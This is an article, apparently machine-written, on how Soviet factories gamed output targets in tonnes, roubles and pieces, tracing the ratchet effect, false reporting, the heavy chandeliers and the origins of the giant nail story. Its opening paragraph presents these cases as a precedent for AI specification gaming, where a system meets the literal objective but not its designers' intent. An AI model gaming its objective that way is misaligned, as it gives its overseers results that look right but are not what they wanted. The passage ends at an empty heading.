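# Soviet production quota gaming as a precedent for AI specification gaming

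## How Soviet factories were given targets and rewarded for meeting them

The Soviet state set factories output targets in tonnes, pieces or roubles, and some factories met them with goods that few people wanted. AI safety researchers cite these factories as a human precedent for specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal objective its designers gave it but not what they intended. In both cases the reward depends on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Both also illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target.

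The law fits Soviet production figures closely. In *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (2002), the economic historian Mark Harrison pointed out that officials at every level used the same statistics to steer the economy and as success indicators for judging factories and rewarding their managers. A factory that supplied the statistics was therefore reporting on its own performance.

### From Gosplan to the factory

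The system took shape at the end of the 1920s. The Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party, was at the top, above the government and Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, which drew up the national economic plan. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) reconstructs how this hierarchy worked in the 1930s from once-secret files of the government, the ministries of heavy and light industry, and three branch administrations, the offices through which a ministry ran its factories.

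Factory targets started as broad national totals. For the last quarter of 1936, the Politburo set industrial output at 19.7 billion roubles, 17.3 per cent above the previous quarter, and added figures for rail freight, investment, and the grain, sugar and vodka to go on sale. This was the most detailed such instruction that Markevich and Gregory found. Gosplan turned such totals into draft targets for each ministry, whose planning department of 50 to 100 staff divided them among the branch administrations. The metals administration then haggled with each steelworks over tonnages. The ministry added up the results and sent them to Gosplan for approval, and they came back down as "final" targets. From 1957 to 1965, regional economic councils replaced most industrial ministries in this chain, but factories still took their plans from above.

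Final targets often came late. In 1937 the Kuznetsk metallurgical works received its second-quarter target for metal spikes three weeks into the quarter, and the metals administration did not approve most of its factories' annual plans until August or September. Until then, factories worked from provisional agreements, which fixed the year's gross output and its breakdown by type. Gross output (in Russian, *val*) is a factory's total production, in physical units or roubles, and was for a long time the main success indicator.

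Planners relied on totals because nobody at the centre could have listed every product. Gosplan had to plan for tens of thousands of farms and factories with a small staff. Markevich and Gregory count about 700 specialists in the mid-1930s, and Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of the archival research, give 900 for the early 1930s. Planners also needed figures they could add up, since a ministry's result was the sum of its factories' results. Pig iron can be added up in tonnes, but for a works that makes forty different machines, the obvious common unit is the rouble. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, a study of Soviet accounting fraud, notes that industrial quotas were usually set in roubles at fixed plan prices, and quotas for food and timber in weight or volume.

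The same difficulty appears in the metals administration's targets. Those for pig iron, steel, ore and coke came first, and those for rolled steel, which was harder to plan, came much later. A shortage of staff only partly explains why targets were crude. Ministries also wanted their plans to be as general as possible so that they could move resources and output between factories as they saw fit, and Gosplan repeatedly struggled to get factory-level figures from them.

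### The bonus and the ratchet

A director's pay depended on the ratio of output to plan and jumped at 100 per cent, so a result of 99 per cent earned hardly more bonus than one of 85. The economist Joseph Berliner described this system in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), drawing on interviews with former Soviet managers who had ended up in the West. According to Berliner's figures, as Harrison reports them, a director who fell one percentage point short of the monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 per cent. Other members of the management team shared in the bonus, so they also lost money when the director missed the target.

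This gave managers a strong reason to reach 100 per cent. The ratchet effect gave them a reason not to go much further. Planners tended to raise next year's target after a good year, so every tonne above plan made the next bonus harder to win. In its simplest form the rule is:

next target = old target + k × (output − old target)

Here k is the share of a factory's above-target output that planners add to its next target. If k is 0, they ignore the excess, and if k is 1, last year's output becomes this year's minimum.

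A hypothetical factory can make 120 units a year and has a target of 100, with k set at 0.5. If it makes all 120, its next target is 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, but if it makes 101, its next target is only 100.5. The table uses hypothetical figures to compare a manager who always produces at capacity with one who always stops one unit above plan.

| Year | Target, producing at capacity | Output | Target, stopping just above plan | Output |
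|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 100.5 | 101.5 |
| 3 | 115 | 120 | 101 | 102 |
| 4 | 117.5 | 120 | 101.5 | 102.5 |

Suppose that in the fourth year coal arrives late and the factory can make only 110. The manager who produced at capacity misses a target of 117.5 and loses the bonus. The cautious manager easily meets a target of 101.5.

Working flat out does not earn more credit for beating the plan over the long run. Each unit above plan raises the target by half a unit, and the target can rise by only 20 before it reaches capacity, so the factory can beat its targets by about 40 units in total, however it spreads them. The first manager produces 35 of those units in three years, while the second can keep beating the target for nearly forty years.

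Real planners were less consistent than this formula. Markevich and Gregory describe bargaining and guesswork, and they do not estimate k. Under the formula, a bad year also leads to a lower target, which factories could not count on. The formula also assumes that the manager will still be there when the higher target arrives, so someone expecting a transfer in the spring had much less to fear from a record year.

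There is some direct evidence that managers aimed to just exceed their targets. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the ratchet formally in 1980, and Harrison uses that work to predict that managers would hold their results to the plan. In 16 cases of false reporting where investigators recorded the percentage claimed, the lowest claim was 100 per cent and the median was 100.9, although the rewards for exceeding the plan were generous. The sample is small and consists entirely of people who were caught lying. In one way that makes it a better test, because supplies of coal or machinery don't limit the figure a manager can invent. But bigger lies may have been easier to spot, which alone could have kept the claims low.

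Superiors sometimes raised targets partway through a plan. In the third quarter of 1937, they raised the Novomoskovsk tin factory's target to 3,000 tonnes and then to 3,800, and its director protested that the increases broke earlier agreements. Managers who expected such increases had good reason to keep reserves.

### Low targets, hidden capacity and hoarded supplies

Managers could respond to a target by bargaining it down and hiding the factory's capacity, by falsifying the record, or by changing what the factory made so that it scored better on the measure. Changing the product is the closest to specification gaming, because the goods exist and the count is accurate. The other responses matter for the comparison partly because people tend to treat all three as the same thing.

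Markevich and Gregory found that each annual or quarterly plan set off thousands of petitions for lower output targets or more supplies. In April 1937 the Ordzhonikidze works asked for a cut of 90 tonnes in its pig iron target, citing an accident at one blast furnace and reduced capacity at another. When the Petrovsky works wanted to cut production at a furnace that was overdue for repair, the metals administration told it to postpone the repair and make more sheet iron. In 1935 timber producers in the Gorky region asked for their target to be reduced from 25 to 23 million cubic metres, citing distance from rivers and a lack of horses. A commission that included the chairman of Gosplan and the timber minister refused the reduction but gave the region 50 extra tractors, which Markevich and Gregory regard as a typical outcome.

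These files do not establish how much of the pleading was honest. Some of the furnaces were broken, but the officials who received the requests had little means of telling which claims were true, so exaggeration was worth trying.

The head of heavy industry was dismayed to learn that factories had met their production plans for years while receiving only 40 to 50 per cent of the materials they had asked for. This is hard to explain unless they had padded their requests heavily. The ministry's supply department admitted that it could not really check orders. Its director described giving one branch 100 units and another 90, then reversing the amounts the next quarter to see what happened, "on the basis of feel; there is no explanation."

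Factories held part of what they obtained in this way in reserve. The managers Berliner described kept unauthorised stocks of materials and equipment, and even spare labour, in case a delivery failed or a target rose sharply. They had to hide these stocks because planners who knew of them would have put them to use. Harrison found a few such cases in the files of the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan in 1952 with equipment that the plan did not list, and an Uzbek cotton farm overstated its yields in 1958 by sowing land it had not declared.

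Only five of the commission's proven cases involved hidden reserves, and in all five an insider had also reported other abuses. Harrison suggests that such cases seldom reached the files because the concealment usually worked. That is plausible, but five cases are too few to show how common the practice was. Berliner's interviews are still the better source for that.

### False reporting

False reporting (*pripiski*, literally "add-ons") meant recording output that a factory or farm had never made. Berliner's informants said that managers rarely risked inventing a figure, which was "a great crime", but frequently "prolonged" the day or the month by counting early output from the next period towards the current one. Later interview studies agreed that false reports were widespread and mostly small, but the interviewees had generally held junior posts and often knew of the larger schemes only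 at second hand.

Harrison checked this against court and party records. A secret decree of July 1946 ordered a campaign against false reporting, and 160 trials followed between October 1946 and June 1947. Officials summarised 59 of them for Moscow. The other set of records covers 101 investigations by the party control commission from 1943 to 1962, and the investigators considered 88 of them proven.

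The frauds were large, averaging 25 per cent of the plan in the ten trials with a figure and 22 per cent in 29 of the party cases. The average loss to the state was about 124,000 roubles in the trials and nearly 1.7 million in the party investigations, when the average monthly wage was between 570 and 1,000 roubles.

Large-scale fraud certainly happened, and the interviews had understated it. But the recorded cases don't show that the typical false report ran to a quarter of the plan, since serious cases were probably the most likely to reach Moscow. Harrison believes that small frauds outnumbered the recorded ones by a factor of a hundred or more. The argument relies on surveys of scientific misconduct, in which many more researchers admit to minor lapses than to fabricating data. The estimate is reasonable, but it rests more on assumptions about human nature than on evidence from Soviet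 factories.

Most of these schemes needed a partner, because a customer waiting for goods would notice that they had not come. On 31 August 1943 tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. That left it 44 per cent short of its September plan at the end of the month, so on 2 October it reported 100.3 per cent fulfilment and spent another fortnight catching up. The regional party leadership knew, and pressed the factory to make up the shortfall quietly. The workers also knew, and they began to grumble when the factory won third prize in a national production contest.

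In 1960, the state procurement office in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes and paid them 680,000 roubles, on the understanding that the farms would "store" the crop until spring. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms bought back the missing crop at the retail price, for 1.4 million roubles. On paper, the farms had met their delivery plan and the office had bought and sold 2,000 tonnes at the proper margin. In fact, the farms lost 720,000 roubles, and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine did not get the potatoes.

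The line between a false report and a bad product was not always clear. At the end of 1960, Chelyabinsk officials accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roof. Harrison classes this as fraud, although the buildings existed.

Punishment varied widely. During the post-war campaign, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months and passed four death sentences. In the party investigations, four out of five cases ended in a transfer or something milder. Local party leaders needed plans to succeed as much as managers did, and Harrison argues that the leadership sometimes preferred a lie to an admission that the plan had been impossible.

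The records also count against an assumption that Western economists had relied on since 1956, when Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating", which held that if managers lied about as much every year, growth rates would be roughly right. Harrison found that cheating came in waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. The 1960 peak coincided with Nikita Khrushchev's campaign to match American meat consumption, in which the province of Riazan reported very large deliveries by slaughtering breeding stock and counting some of the meat more than once. A few dozen cases are weak evidence of a national trend. However, the average loss rose along with the number of cases, and one would expect it to fall if investigators had simply become stricter and begun to catch smaller offences.

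### What the archives changed

Older accounts of the Soviet factory have held up well against the archives. In the opening chapter of Gregory (2001), *Behind the Facade of Stalin's Command Economy*, a collection of archival studies, Berliner wrote that the country in the files was "perfectly recognizable" to those who had studied it from outside. He wrote that the archives had added least about factories and farms, and much more about ministries and the leadership. Berliner had helped found the field he was judging, but Markevich and Gregory reach much the same verdict. Earlier scholars already knew about the late plans, the gaming of superiors and the fixation on output.

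The bigger corrections concern the people who set the targets. Markevich and Gregory found that the leadership's wishes for particular industrial products hardly entered the normal planning process. The bodies that would have to carry out the plans did much of the detailed planning, and a factory might draft the order that its branch administration then signed. This complicates the familiar picture of a planner who knew exactly what was wanted and a factory that subverted it. Gregory and Harrison recall that, before the archives opened, economists tended to assume that technocratic planners at the centre held a great deal of power.

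A full factory plan set targets for costs, profits, productivity and other measures, but in the 1930s many factories never compiled one, or did so only after the fact to satisfy reporting rules. Western writers had nonetheless given these plans much attention. In 1937 the government declared that it would judge factories by finished goods of the proper quality and assortment instead of gross output, but factories often had no targets for these.

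## What factories made when output was counted in tonnes, roubles or pieces

In 1937 the Soviet government promised to judge factories by the quality and assortment of their goods. On 29 June 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was still complaining that factories earned bonuses for sheer weight, this time to a Communist Party Central Committee meeting on technical progress. His speech contains two of the most repeated stories about Soviet planning, the heavy chandeliers and the oversized furniture, although later writers changed some of the details.

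### Tonnes

Khrushchev told the meeting that factories had been making chandeliers to be heavy rather than to look good in a home. Planners valued output by the tonne, so a heavier chandelier earned the factory more. The chandeliers weighed many poods (a pood is about 16 kilograms) and used up copper where iron or wood would have done. Khrushchev asked who needed such a plan and whom it gave light to.

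Khrushchev named no factory and gave no actual weights, and "many poods" may well have been a comic exaggeration. The pay rule is harder to dismiss, because he was addressing officials who ran industry and would have known whether lamp factories had plans in tonnes.

He also said that planners set targets by weight for many engineering products, so that machine frames came out twice as heavy as they needed to be. "Twice" is an unsupported round figure, but the waste would have mattered more than a few ugly lamps. It would also have been harder to detect, because some extra mass in a machine tool damps vibration, and an outsider could not easily tell padding from good engineering.

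Michael Ellman's *Planning Problems in the USSR* describes a chemical-equipment factory in Tambov, south-east of Moscow, that avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its output was measured by weight. This is better evidence than the chandeliers because it ties the choice to a specific plant and product. The loss was also more serious, since customers went without better equipment.

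Sheet steel is the standard example in Western accounts. Nove writes in *An Economic History of the USSR* (1992) that mills made it too heavy because their plans were in tonnes, and accepting orders for thin sheet put the plan at risk. He had called this notorious in *The Soviet Economic System* (1977), adding that sheet glass was too heavy and paper too thick for the same reason. A thousand square metres of steel sheet weighs about 7.85 tonnes at one millimetre thick and 15.7 tonnes at two, so a mill that supplied the thicker sheet got twice the credit for covering the same area. A machine works that bought the sheet and had its own plan in tonnes had little reason to object.

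Nove described such examples as "semi-anecdotal". He took the chandeliers and the furniture from Khrushchev's speech, as printed in *Pravda* on 2 July 1959. *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (Nove, 1958) had already introduced the subject to the Western literature before that speech.

Later versions of these stories add details. In a passage from *Why Nations Fail* quoted by the John Locke Foundation, an American think tank, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson write that the chandeliers "could hardly hang from the ceilings". Khrushchev's passage on chandeliers doesn't mention ceilings. Acemoglu and Robinson also write that steel sheet was too heavy when the plan was in tonnes and too thin when it was in area. Nove's history gives only the heavy sheet. The thin sheet is plausible, since a plan in square metres would reward a mill for rolling the same steel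 thinner, but someone could have inferred it from the incentive without knowing of an actual case.

### Roubles, pieces and tonne-kilometres

A target in roubles allowed planners to add up unlike goods, but it rewarded factories for making expensive ones. Khrushchev said that furniture factories had plans in roubles, so they gained more by making one massive armchair with extras than by making simple chairs, since they would have needed a great many of those to reach the same sum. He said that everyone understood and discussed this, yet factories kept making the armchairs. Again he named no factory. Nove's retelling has sofas instead of armchairs, which doesn't affect the argument but shows how easily details change, even when the writer is careful.

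Gross output in roubles also included the cost of the materials a factory bought. A clothing factory that put 20 roubles of work into a coat made from 60 roubles' worth of cloth would report 80 roubles of output. If it switched to cloth costing 120 roubles, it would report 140 for the same work.

Rouble targets also distorted services. Nove describes organisations in the late Brezhnev years that were supposed to serve farms but fulfilled plans measured in millions of roubles instead of doing what the farms needed.

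Counting in pieces rewarded whatever was small or quick to make. Apart from the nail stories, the evidence for this is thinner. Myles Kelleher's *Social Problems in a Free Society* describes an unnamed shoe factory that got more pairs out of its leather by making them small. It produced 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes, although customers had more need of men's shoes in various sizes. Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning* described a system that valued 100 trucks prone to breakdown more highly than ten that ran well, but this is an illustration of the incentive, not a report on a particular truck factory.

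Transport output was measured in tonne-kilometres, the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels. A lorry that carries five tonnes for 100 kilometres scores 500, whether or not anyone wants the load. Nove reports that vehicles made useless journeys to fulfil such plans.

### The Saratov machine-tool plant

The best-documented case in Khrushchev's speech was a plant in Saratov that made gear-cutting machine tools under a director named Zakharov. The plant was still producing an outdated machine for bevel gears, although designers had created automated models in 1955 that were 50 per cent more productive. Khrushchev said the plant kept making the old machine because its production line ran smoothly and a new model would mean setting the line up again. Meanwhile, the regional economic council had paid the plant's workers several hundred thousand roubles in bonuses for exceeding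 the plan. Zakharov received 21,000 roubles of this, at least 21 months' pay for an average worker.

Khrushchev named a plant, a person and a sum, so officials in Saratov could have checked his claim. But he supplied the motive himself, and the passage contains no reply from Zakharov, who may have had other reasons for the delay, such as a shortage of parts for the new model.

The incentive he described follows from the bonus threshold. A changeover reduces output now and may lose the director a bonus, while most of the benefit of a better machine goes to the customer. Nove makes the same point about new designs and methods in general. Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist critic of the Soviet system, quotes a Moscow party secretary, Kapitonov, who said that many managers were "clinging firmly to obsolete equipment" to fulfil their plans. Kapitonov was talking about the machines factories used, whereas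 Zakharov's plant sold machines, but the plan discouraged change in both cases.

Bad products also had other causes. Khrushchev read out a letter from an engineer who had received a set of maize-growing machinery with four valve springs missing, rods of unequal length and gears fitted off their marks. He blamed slackness and irresponsibility, and guessed that the factory had received a bonus. A count of finished machines would not have penalised these faults, but there is no sign that anyone left out the springs to raise the count, so this is weak evidence of gaming.

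### A worked example

A hypothetical lamp factory shows why the choice of product could matter much more than effort. It has 3,000 hours of labour and a target of 5 tonnes, and it can make either 5-kilogram or 30-kilogram lamps.

| | Light lamp | Heavy lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 kg | 30 kg |
| Labour per lamp | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| Lamps from 3,000 hours | 300 | 200 |
| Total weight | 1.5 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
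| Share of target | 30% | 120% |

If the factory makes only light lamps, it supplies 300 homes and misses its plan by 70 per cent. If it makes only heavy ones, it supplies 200 homes and uses four times as much material, but it earns its bonus without misreporting the weight it produced.

Working harder would not let the staff reach 5 tonnes with light lamps alone. An hour's work yields half a kilogram of light lamps, against two kilograms of heavy ones, so the staff would have to work more than three times as fast. A director who wanted to please some customers could still make 156 heavy lamps and 66 light ones, which together weigh 5.01 tonnes. Because of the ratchet effect, this might be wiser than delivering 6 tonnes.

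A target of 5 tonnes also assumes that the factory will make mostly heavy lamps. Nove writes that planners in practice worked from statistics of past performance. If last year's lamps were heavy, this year's tonnage target would be too high to meet with light ones, so the plan itself would keep the factory making heavy lamps.

### More indicators and net output

The planners knew about these problems, and one way they repeatedly tried to fix them was by adding conditions to the bonus. Managers had to meet the plan for assortment as well as the total, reduce costs and stay within the wage plan. In the lamp factory, an assortment target of 60 light lamps would leave time for 160 heavy ones. Together they would weigh 5.1 tonnes, enough for the bonus, so the director would have to make both kinds to earn it. A target of 150 light lamps would leave time for only 100 heavy ones. The total would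 then be 3.75 tonnes, too little for the bonus, so the director would no longer have a reason to make any light lamps.

But each new indicator caused its own problems. Nove gives the example of cost reduction, which often hindered product improvement. Adding indicators also made conflicts between them more likely and gave the centre more details to get right. Cutting the list caused problems too, because if frying pans or electric irons were missing from the central plan, factories tended not to make them and used the capacity for something the centre had asked for.

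Under Khrushchev, planners also experimented with counting only the work that a factory itself added. This "normed value of processing" in principle credited the factory with a standard amount for processing each product and left out the materials. It removed the reward for expensive cloth in the clothing example. It would also remove the advantage of the heavy lamp if the credit followed labour time, since 300 light lamps and 200 heavy ones both take 3,000 hours. The factory would then have no reason to prefer either lamp or to find out which one people wanted. A 1974 reform brought back a version of this measure, but Nove says that it proved unworkable and that gross output remained in use, along with targets in tonnes and square metres.

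### The 1965 reform

The premier, Alexei Kosygin, presented the most ambitious attempt at reform to the Central Committee on 27 September 1965, as the Georgian newspaper Zaria Vostoka (1965) reported the next day. The reform was supposed to cut the number of compulsory indicators and give managers more freedom, and it tied bonuses more closely to sales and profitability. Planners also recalculated prices and introduced a charge on capital, averaging 6 per cent, so factories no longer got equipment for free.

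If sales were counted, a lamp nobody bought would no longer help a factory meet its target. *Economic Reform*, a Soviet defence of the change, made a broader case for profit, arguing that it reflected every side of a factory's work, including its use of labour and equipment and the quality and range of its products. Fedorenko (1967), in *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, expected the reform to make production more efficient.

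Nove judged that by 1970 little was left of the new managerial powers. Ministries could still give orders on matters that the reform had left to managers. They changed plans partway through and rewrote the bonus rules. Extra profit was likely to end up in the state budget. Bonuses still depended mainly on fulfilling the plan, so managers did best with a modest plan.

Profit guides a factory towards what people want only if prices respond to demand. Soviet prices did not, and better administration could not have fixed this. If the official price list allows 30 roubles of profit on the heavy lamp and 10 on the light one, the invented factory earns 6,000 roubles from heavy lamps and 3,000 from light ones, however much its customers prefer the light ones. The sales condition would have stopped the factory from favouring heavy lamps only if buyers could refuse them. Some goods became unsaleable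 as living standards rose, but where shortages persisted, people often had to buy what was available.

Nove thought the problem was so hard to remove because the plan had to do what both customers and prices do in a market. In principle, a total such as 5 tonnes of lamps should be the sum of what users need. Central planners never had the time or information to add up those needs, so they set the total first and factories found products that added up to it. Nove wrote that it would have been a miracle if those had also been the products users required.

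*The central planning model of the Soviet Union of 1950-1970s* (Popov, 2022) reports that Gosplan balanced supply and demand for about 2,000 groups of products, which the state supply committee split into about 15,000 and the ministries into about 50,000. After a final subdivision, the plan covered between 500,000 and 750,000 items, while factories made about 25 million varieties. Planners therefore specified at most 3 per cent of these varieties, and factories had room to choose among the rest.

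### Growth, and how common the distortions were

The Soviet economy grew too fast for its factories to have made only useless goods. Popov, drawing on the economic historian Robert Allen, writes that only Japan grew faster from 1928 to 1970. Western estimates put annual growth in output per worker at 5.8 per cent in the 1950s, 3.0 per cent in the 1960s and 1.4 per cent in 1980–87. Popov attributes the slowdown mainly to ageing plant and equipment, which planners did not replace quickly enough.

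The CIA argued in a declassified analysis that the official Soviet growth rates were too high, partly because gross output led to double counting and partly because factories could pass off price rises as new products. It noted that an index built from a sample of commodities could avoid this. Such an index helps with inflated prices, but if it counts steel in tonnes, sheet that is too thick still counts in full.

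Even so, most of the growth was real, and an economy can grow while wasting a good deal of its output. If a fifth of output is useless in both 1950 and 1960, the useful part still doubles when the total doubles. A constant share of waste makes a country poorer but doesn't slow its growth. Much of the distorted output was also still useful, since a machine with twice the necessary iron in its frame can still cut metal.

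The damage probably increased over time. Nove compares Stalin's system to a Western war economy, with a few overriding priorities and neglected sectors that absorbed the mistakes. Under Khrushchev, housing, food and consumer goods became priorities too. A steel shortage is easy to express in tonnes, but it is much harder to express what makes a good armchair in one number. This would explain how the same methods could produce rapid growth in the 1950s and so many complaints by the end of the decade.

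None of these sources estimates what share of Soviet output was distorted in this way. Nove thought it would be easy to collect many examples, but they come largely from people who were arguing for change and had reason to choose the worst. False reporting left court and party files because it was a crime. Making heavy lamps was not a crime, and as Khrushchev complained about Zakharov, nobody called the director to account. The best evidence that the problem was widespread is indirect. The leadership rewrote the rules for all of industry in 1965 and again in 1974, which it would probably not have done for a few isolated cases.

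## Where the giant nail story comes from

The most often repeated Soviet example is a nail factory. It made tiny nails when its target was a number of nails, and when Moscow switched the target to tonnes, it made huge ones, or in some versions a single gigantic one. The giant nail comes from a magazine cartoon, apparently from 1954. The switch from small nails to large ones dates back at least to a 1957 American news report, which does not mention a giant nail. Later writers combined the two.

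### The Krokodil cartoon

The cartoon appeared in *Krokodil* ("Crocodile"), a Soviet satirical magazine. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a website where users check popular claims, places it on page 5 of issue 5 for 1954. It shows an enormous nail hanging from a crane. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and a factory official replies that this doesn't matter, and the main thing is that they have fulfilled the nail plan in one go. The caption does not mention tonnes, but the joke depends on the plan being measured in them, because the giant nail would count as only one nail if the plan were measured in pieces.

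If the issue number is right, the cartoon probably came out around 20 February 1954. In 1953, Krokodil's sixth issue came out on 28 February and its thirty-fifth on 20 December, which fits a schedule of three issues a month. Others date the cartoon to about 1960. The exact date and the artist are unconfirmed.

*Krokodil* was an official publication. It began in 1922 as a free Sunday supplement for subscribers to a new newspaper, *Rabochii* ("The Worker") (Tarasova, 2025, *Satirizing Censorship in Early Soviet Culture*). The newspaper belonged to the Orgburo, a body of the party's Central Committee, according to *Satirical Materials in the Magazine Krokodil* (Egorov, 2024). By 1953 the publishing house of *Pravda*, the party's daily, was printing 350,000 copies of each 16-page issue. *Must Strike with Laughter*, Chervyakov's history of the magazine's Cold War cartoonists, calls *Krokodil*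 a vital part of the propaganda machine.

Factory managers were among the magazine's regular targets. Klinova and Trofimov (2017), in *Constructing a Negative Image of the Economic Manager*, used statistical methods to study how the magazine portrayed managers between 1953 and 1964. They found that it most emphasized conduct that cost the state money, such as mismanagement and bureaucratic habits. The state also paid for posters that mocked bureaucracy, and Harvard Magazine's *The Fighting Pencil* links them to the reassessment that followed Stalin's death in March 1953. If the usual date is right, the nail cartoon came out within a year of his death.

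The cartoon is therefore good evidence that the complaint was familiar. Five years before Khrushchev complained about heavy chandeliers, the editors expected readers to recognise a factory focused on tonnage and expected the party to permit the joke. The cartoon is not evidence that anyone made such a nail. One commenter on Skeptics Stack Exchange objects that the artist may have been exaggerating a real factory that made only large nails. That is possible, but neither the drawing nor the caption identifies one.

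The drawing also makes the factory official look foolish, although someone above him had presumably approved a plan measured in tonnes. Official criticism often stopped at the factory level. In a 1989 interview, a Soviet statistical official said that attacks on false reporting concentrated on "petty targets", meaning enterprises, and were weaker against more important targets.

### The Newsweek report

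In 1957 the American magazine *Newsweek* described a nail factory at "Kubishev" on the Volga, evidently Kuibyshev, the city now called Samara. According to the passage that Skeptics Stack Exchange reproduces, the factory had a target for the number of nails, and its manager beat it by making only small ones. The "Construction Trust" then reported a shortage of large nails. The authorities changed the target from number to weight, and the manager switched entirely to large nails. He had no reason to make medium nails under either target, so he never made any.

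In this account, every nail the factory made was useful. Builders needed both small and large nails, but the factory supplied only one size at a time.

The report is better evidence than the cartoon, since it presents the events as fact and names a city. But it does not name the factory or the manager, and it gives no dates, quantities or source. "Construction Trust" was a common type of Soviet building organisation, so the term alone does not identify a particular one. *Newsweek* could have taken the story from a Soviet newspaper, a traveller or a joke. A commenter on the same site raised the possibility that it was a joke, and added that the events might have been years old by 1957.

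No earlier or independent account of the Kuibyshev factory has turned up. Users who looked for one found only cases about other goods, such as the Tambov plant's chemical equipment and the shoes in Meyer Kron's memoir. Kron describes a factory that labelled cut, unassembled leather as complete shoes, which is closer to false reporting because the factory was counting shoes that did not yet exist.

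Without a second source, the best way to check the story is to ask whether the manager's behaviour makes sense. The table gives hypothetical figures for a machine that can make three sizes of nail.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of one nail | 1 g | 5 g | 20 g |
| Nails per minute | 400 | 250 | 120 |
| Weight per minute | 0.4 kg | 1.25 kg | 2.4 kg |

A factory does best by making small nails if its target is a number of nails, and large nails if its target is a weight. Medium nails come second on both, so a manager who cared only about the target would never make them. This makes the *Newsweek* story believable. But anyone who understood the targets could have deduced that medium nails would be missing, so that detail adds little to the report's credibility, even though it sounds like something a witness noticed.

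The half of the story about weight works only if the factory is short of machine time rather than steel. A tonne of steel makes roughly a tonne of nails, whatever their size, so a factory that was short of steel but had machine time to spare would gain nothing under a weight target by making large ones. Under a target by number, the same tonne makes a million small nails or 50,000 large ones, so making small nails helps the factory meet its target whether it is short of steel or of time. Soviet factories were often waiting for materials, so a target by number would have distorted nail sizes more reliably than a target by weight.

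A factory is also less likely to have switched entirely to one size of nail than to have shifted part of its output. Some plans included targets for assortment, and customers could complain, as the builders in the story did. Making too many small nails and too few large ones would fit the incentives just as well, but it would make a less memorable story.

### How later versions changed

Time's *Russia* (1964), a cover story on the Soviet economy and the rising politician Leonid Brezhnev, has the earliest known version with gold nails. In its example, a factory would concentrate on the smallest nails if planners measured output in millions of nails, and would make only big ones if they measured weight. If they set the quota in roubles, "Russia would have its first Solid Gold Nail Factory". The gold nails are plainly a joke about how rouble targets rewarded the use of expensive materials. The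 rest of the sentence is also conditional, and it does not mention Kuibyshev or any other place. Time says its Moscow bureau chief, Israel Shenker, did much of the reporting, but the nails appear as an illustration of the rules, not as something he had found.

The same article has a stronger case that never became famous. Employees at the Moscow Cable Factory cut its copper consumption by 260 tons in 1963. But that year's plan required the factory to supply other producers with 590 tons more waste metal than it could deliver without making scrap on purpose. The factory was fined $102,000 for missing its waste target, so it was penalized for a real saving. Time gives no source for this either, but it names the factory and the sums.

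Economists who wrote about the giant nail generally called it a cartoon. Nove's *The Soviet Economic System* (1977) describes a cartoon in which the nail hangs in a workshop and the director points to it as the month's plan fulfilled. Kelleher's *Social Problems in a Free Society* mentions the cartoon in brackets, beside a conditional version of the switch in which nails are "pinlike" if the target is set by number and very heavy if it is set by weight. Despite the brackets, a hurried reader could easily think that one factory had done all of it.

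Some people trace the story to the American economist Robert Heilbroner. A commenter on Skeptics Stack Exchange points to a website that credits an article in *The New Yorker* of 10 September 1990, which appeared 36 years too late to be the origin. In his article on socialism for Econlib, an online economics library, Heilbroner calls the nail "a famous cartoon" in *Krokodil* and describes it hanging from one crane.

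Paul Craig Roberts, an economist who served in the US Treasury under Ronald Reagan, remembered a cartoon with two cranes. In a memoir quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange, he wrote that the manager receives the Order of Lenin for exceeding his tonnage. In *Potemkin America*, an essay from the Obama years, he kept the cranes but changed the award to Hero of the Soviet Union, a title given mainly for bravery in war. The *Krokodil* caption mentions no award. Roberts may have been thinking of another cartoon, since Soviet magazines could have used the idea more than once, but the change of award suggests that his memory was unreliable.

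The same essay quotes Khrushchev as complaining that chandeliers "pull the ceilings down on our heads", a line missing from the 1959 passage. He may have said it on another occasion, but, as with the nail story, the later version is funnier than the documented one. Roberts writes that a target by weight would produce nail assortments "weighted heavily with large sizes", which is less dramatic than the complete switch *Newsweek* described and easier to believe.

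Some versions on the web add dates. Syed (2023), in *Off the Mark*, sets the events during a nail shortage "in Lenin's time", but calls the story an urban legend. Lenin died in January 1924, several years before the system of factory targets took shape. Curated SQL's *Goodhart's Law and KPIs* quotes a version by Alexander Arvidsson that gives the year as 1974 and reverses the order. In his version, the factories first make a few enormous nails to meet a target in tonnes, then millions of flimsy ones to meet a target by number. Arvidsson states this as fact, without naming a factory. By 1974 the cartoon was probably twenty years old and the *Newsweek* report seventeen.

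The change in the nails themselves matters more than the reversed order. The factory in *Newsweek* made usable nails in the wrong proportions. In Syed's version, both the tiny nails and the giant ones are useless, and in Arvidsson's, the whole industry produces "almost nothing of value". A questioner on Skeptics Stack Exchange had heard a milder version, in which the big nails resembled railway spikes and weighed a pound each. Such changes turn a story about builders who could not get the size they needed into one about an industry that made rubbish. The story about the builders is closer to the better-documented Soviet cases, in which the goods were usually still of some use.

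### Which parts are true

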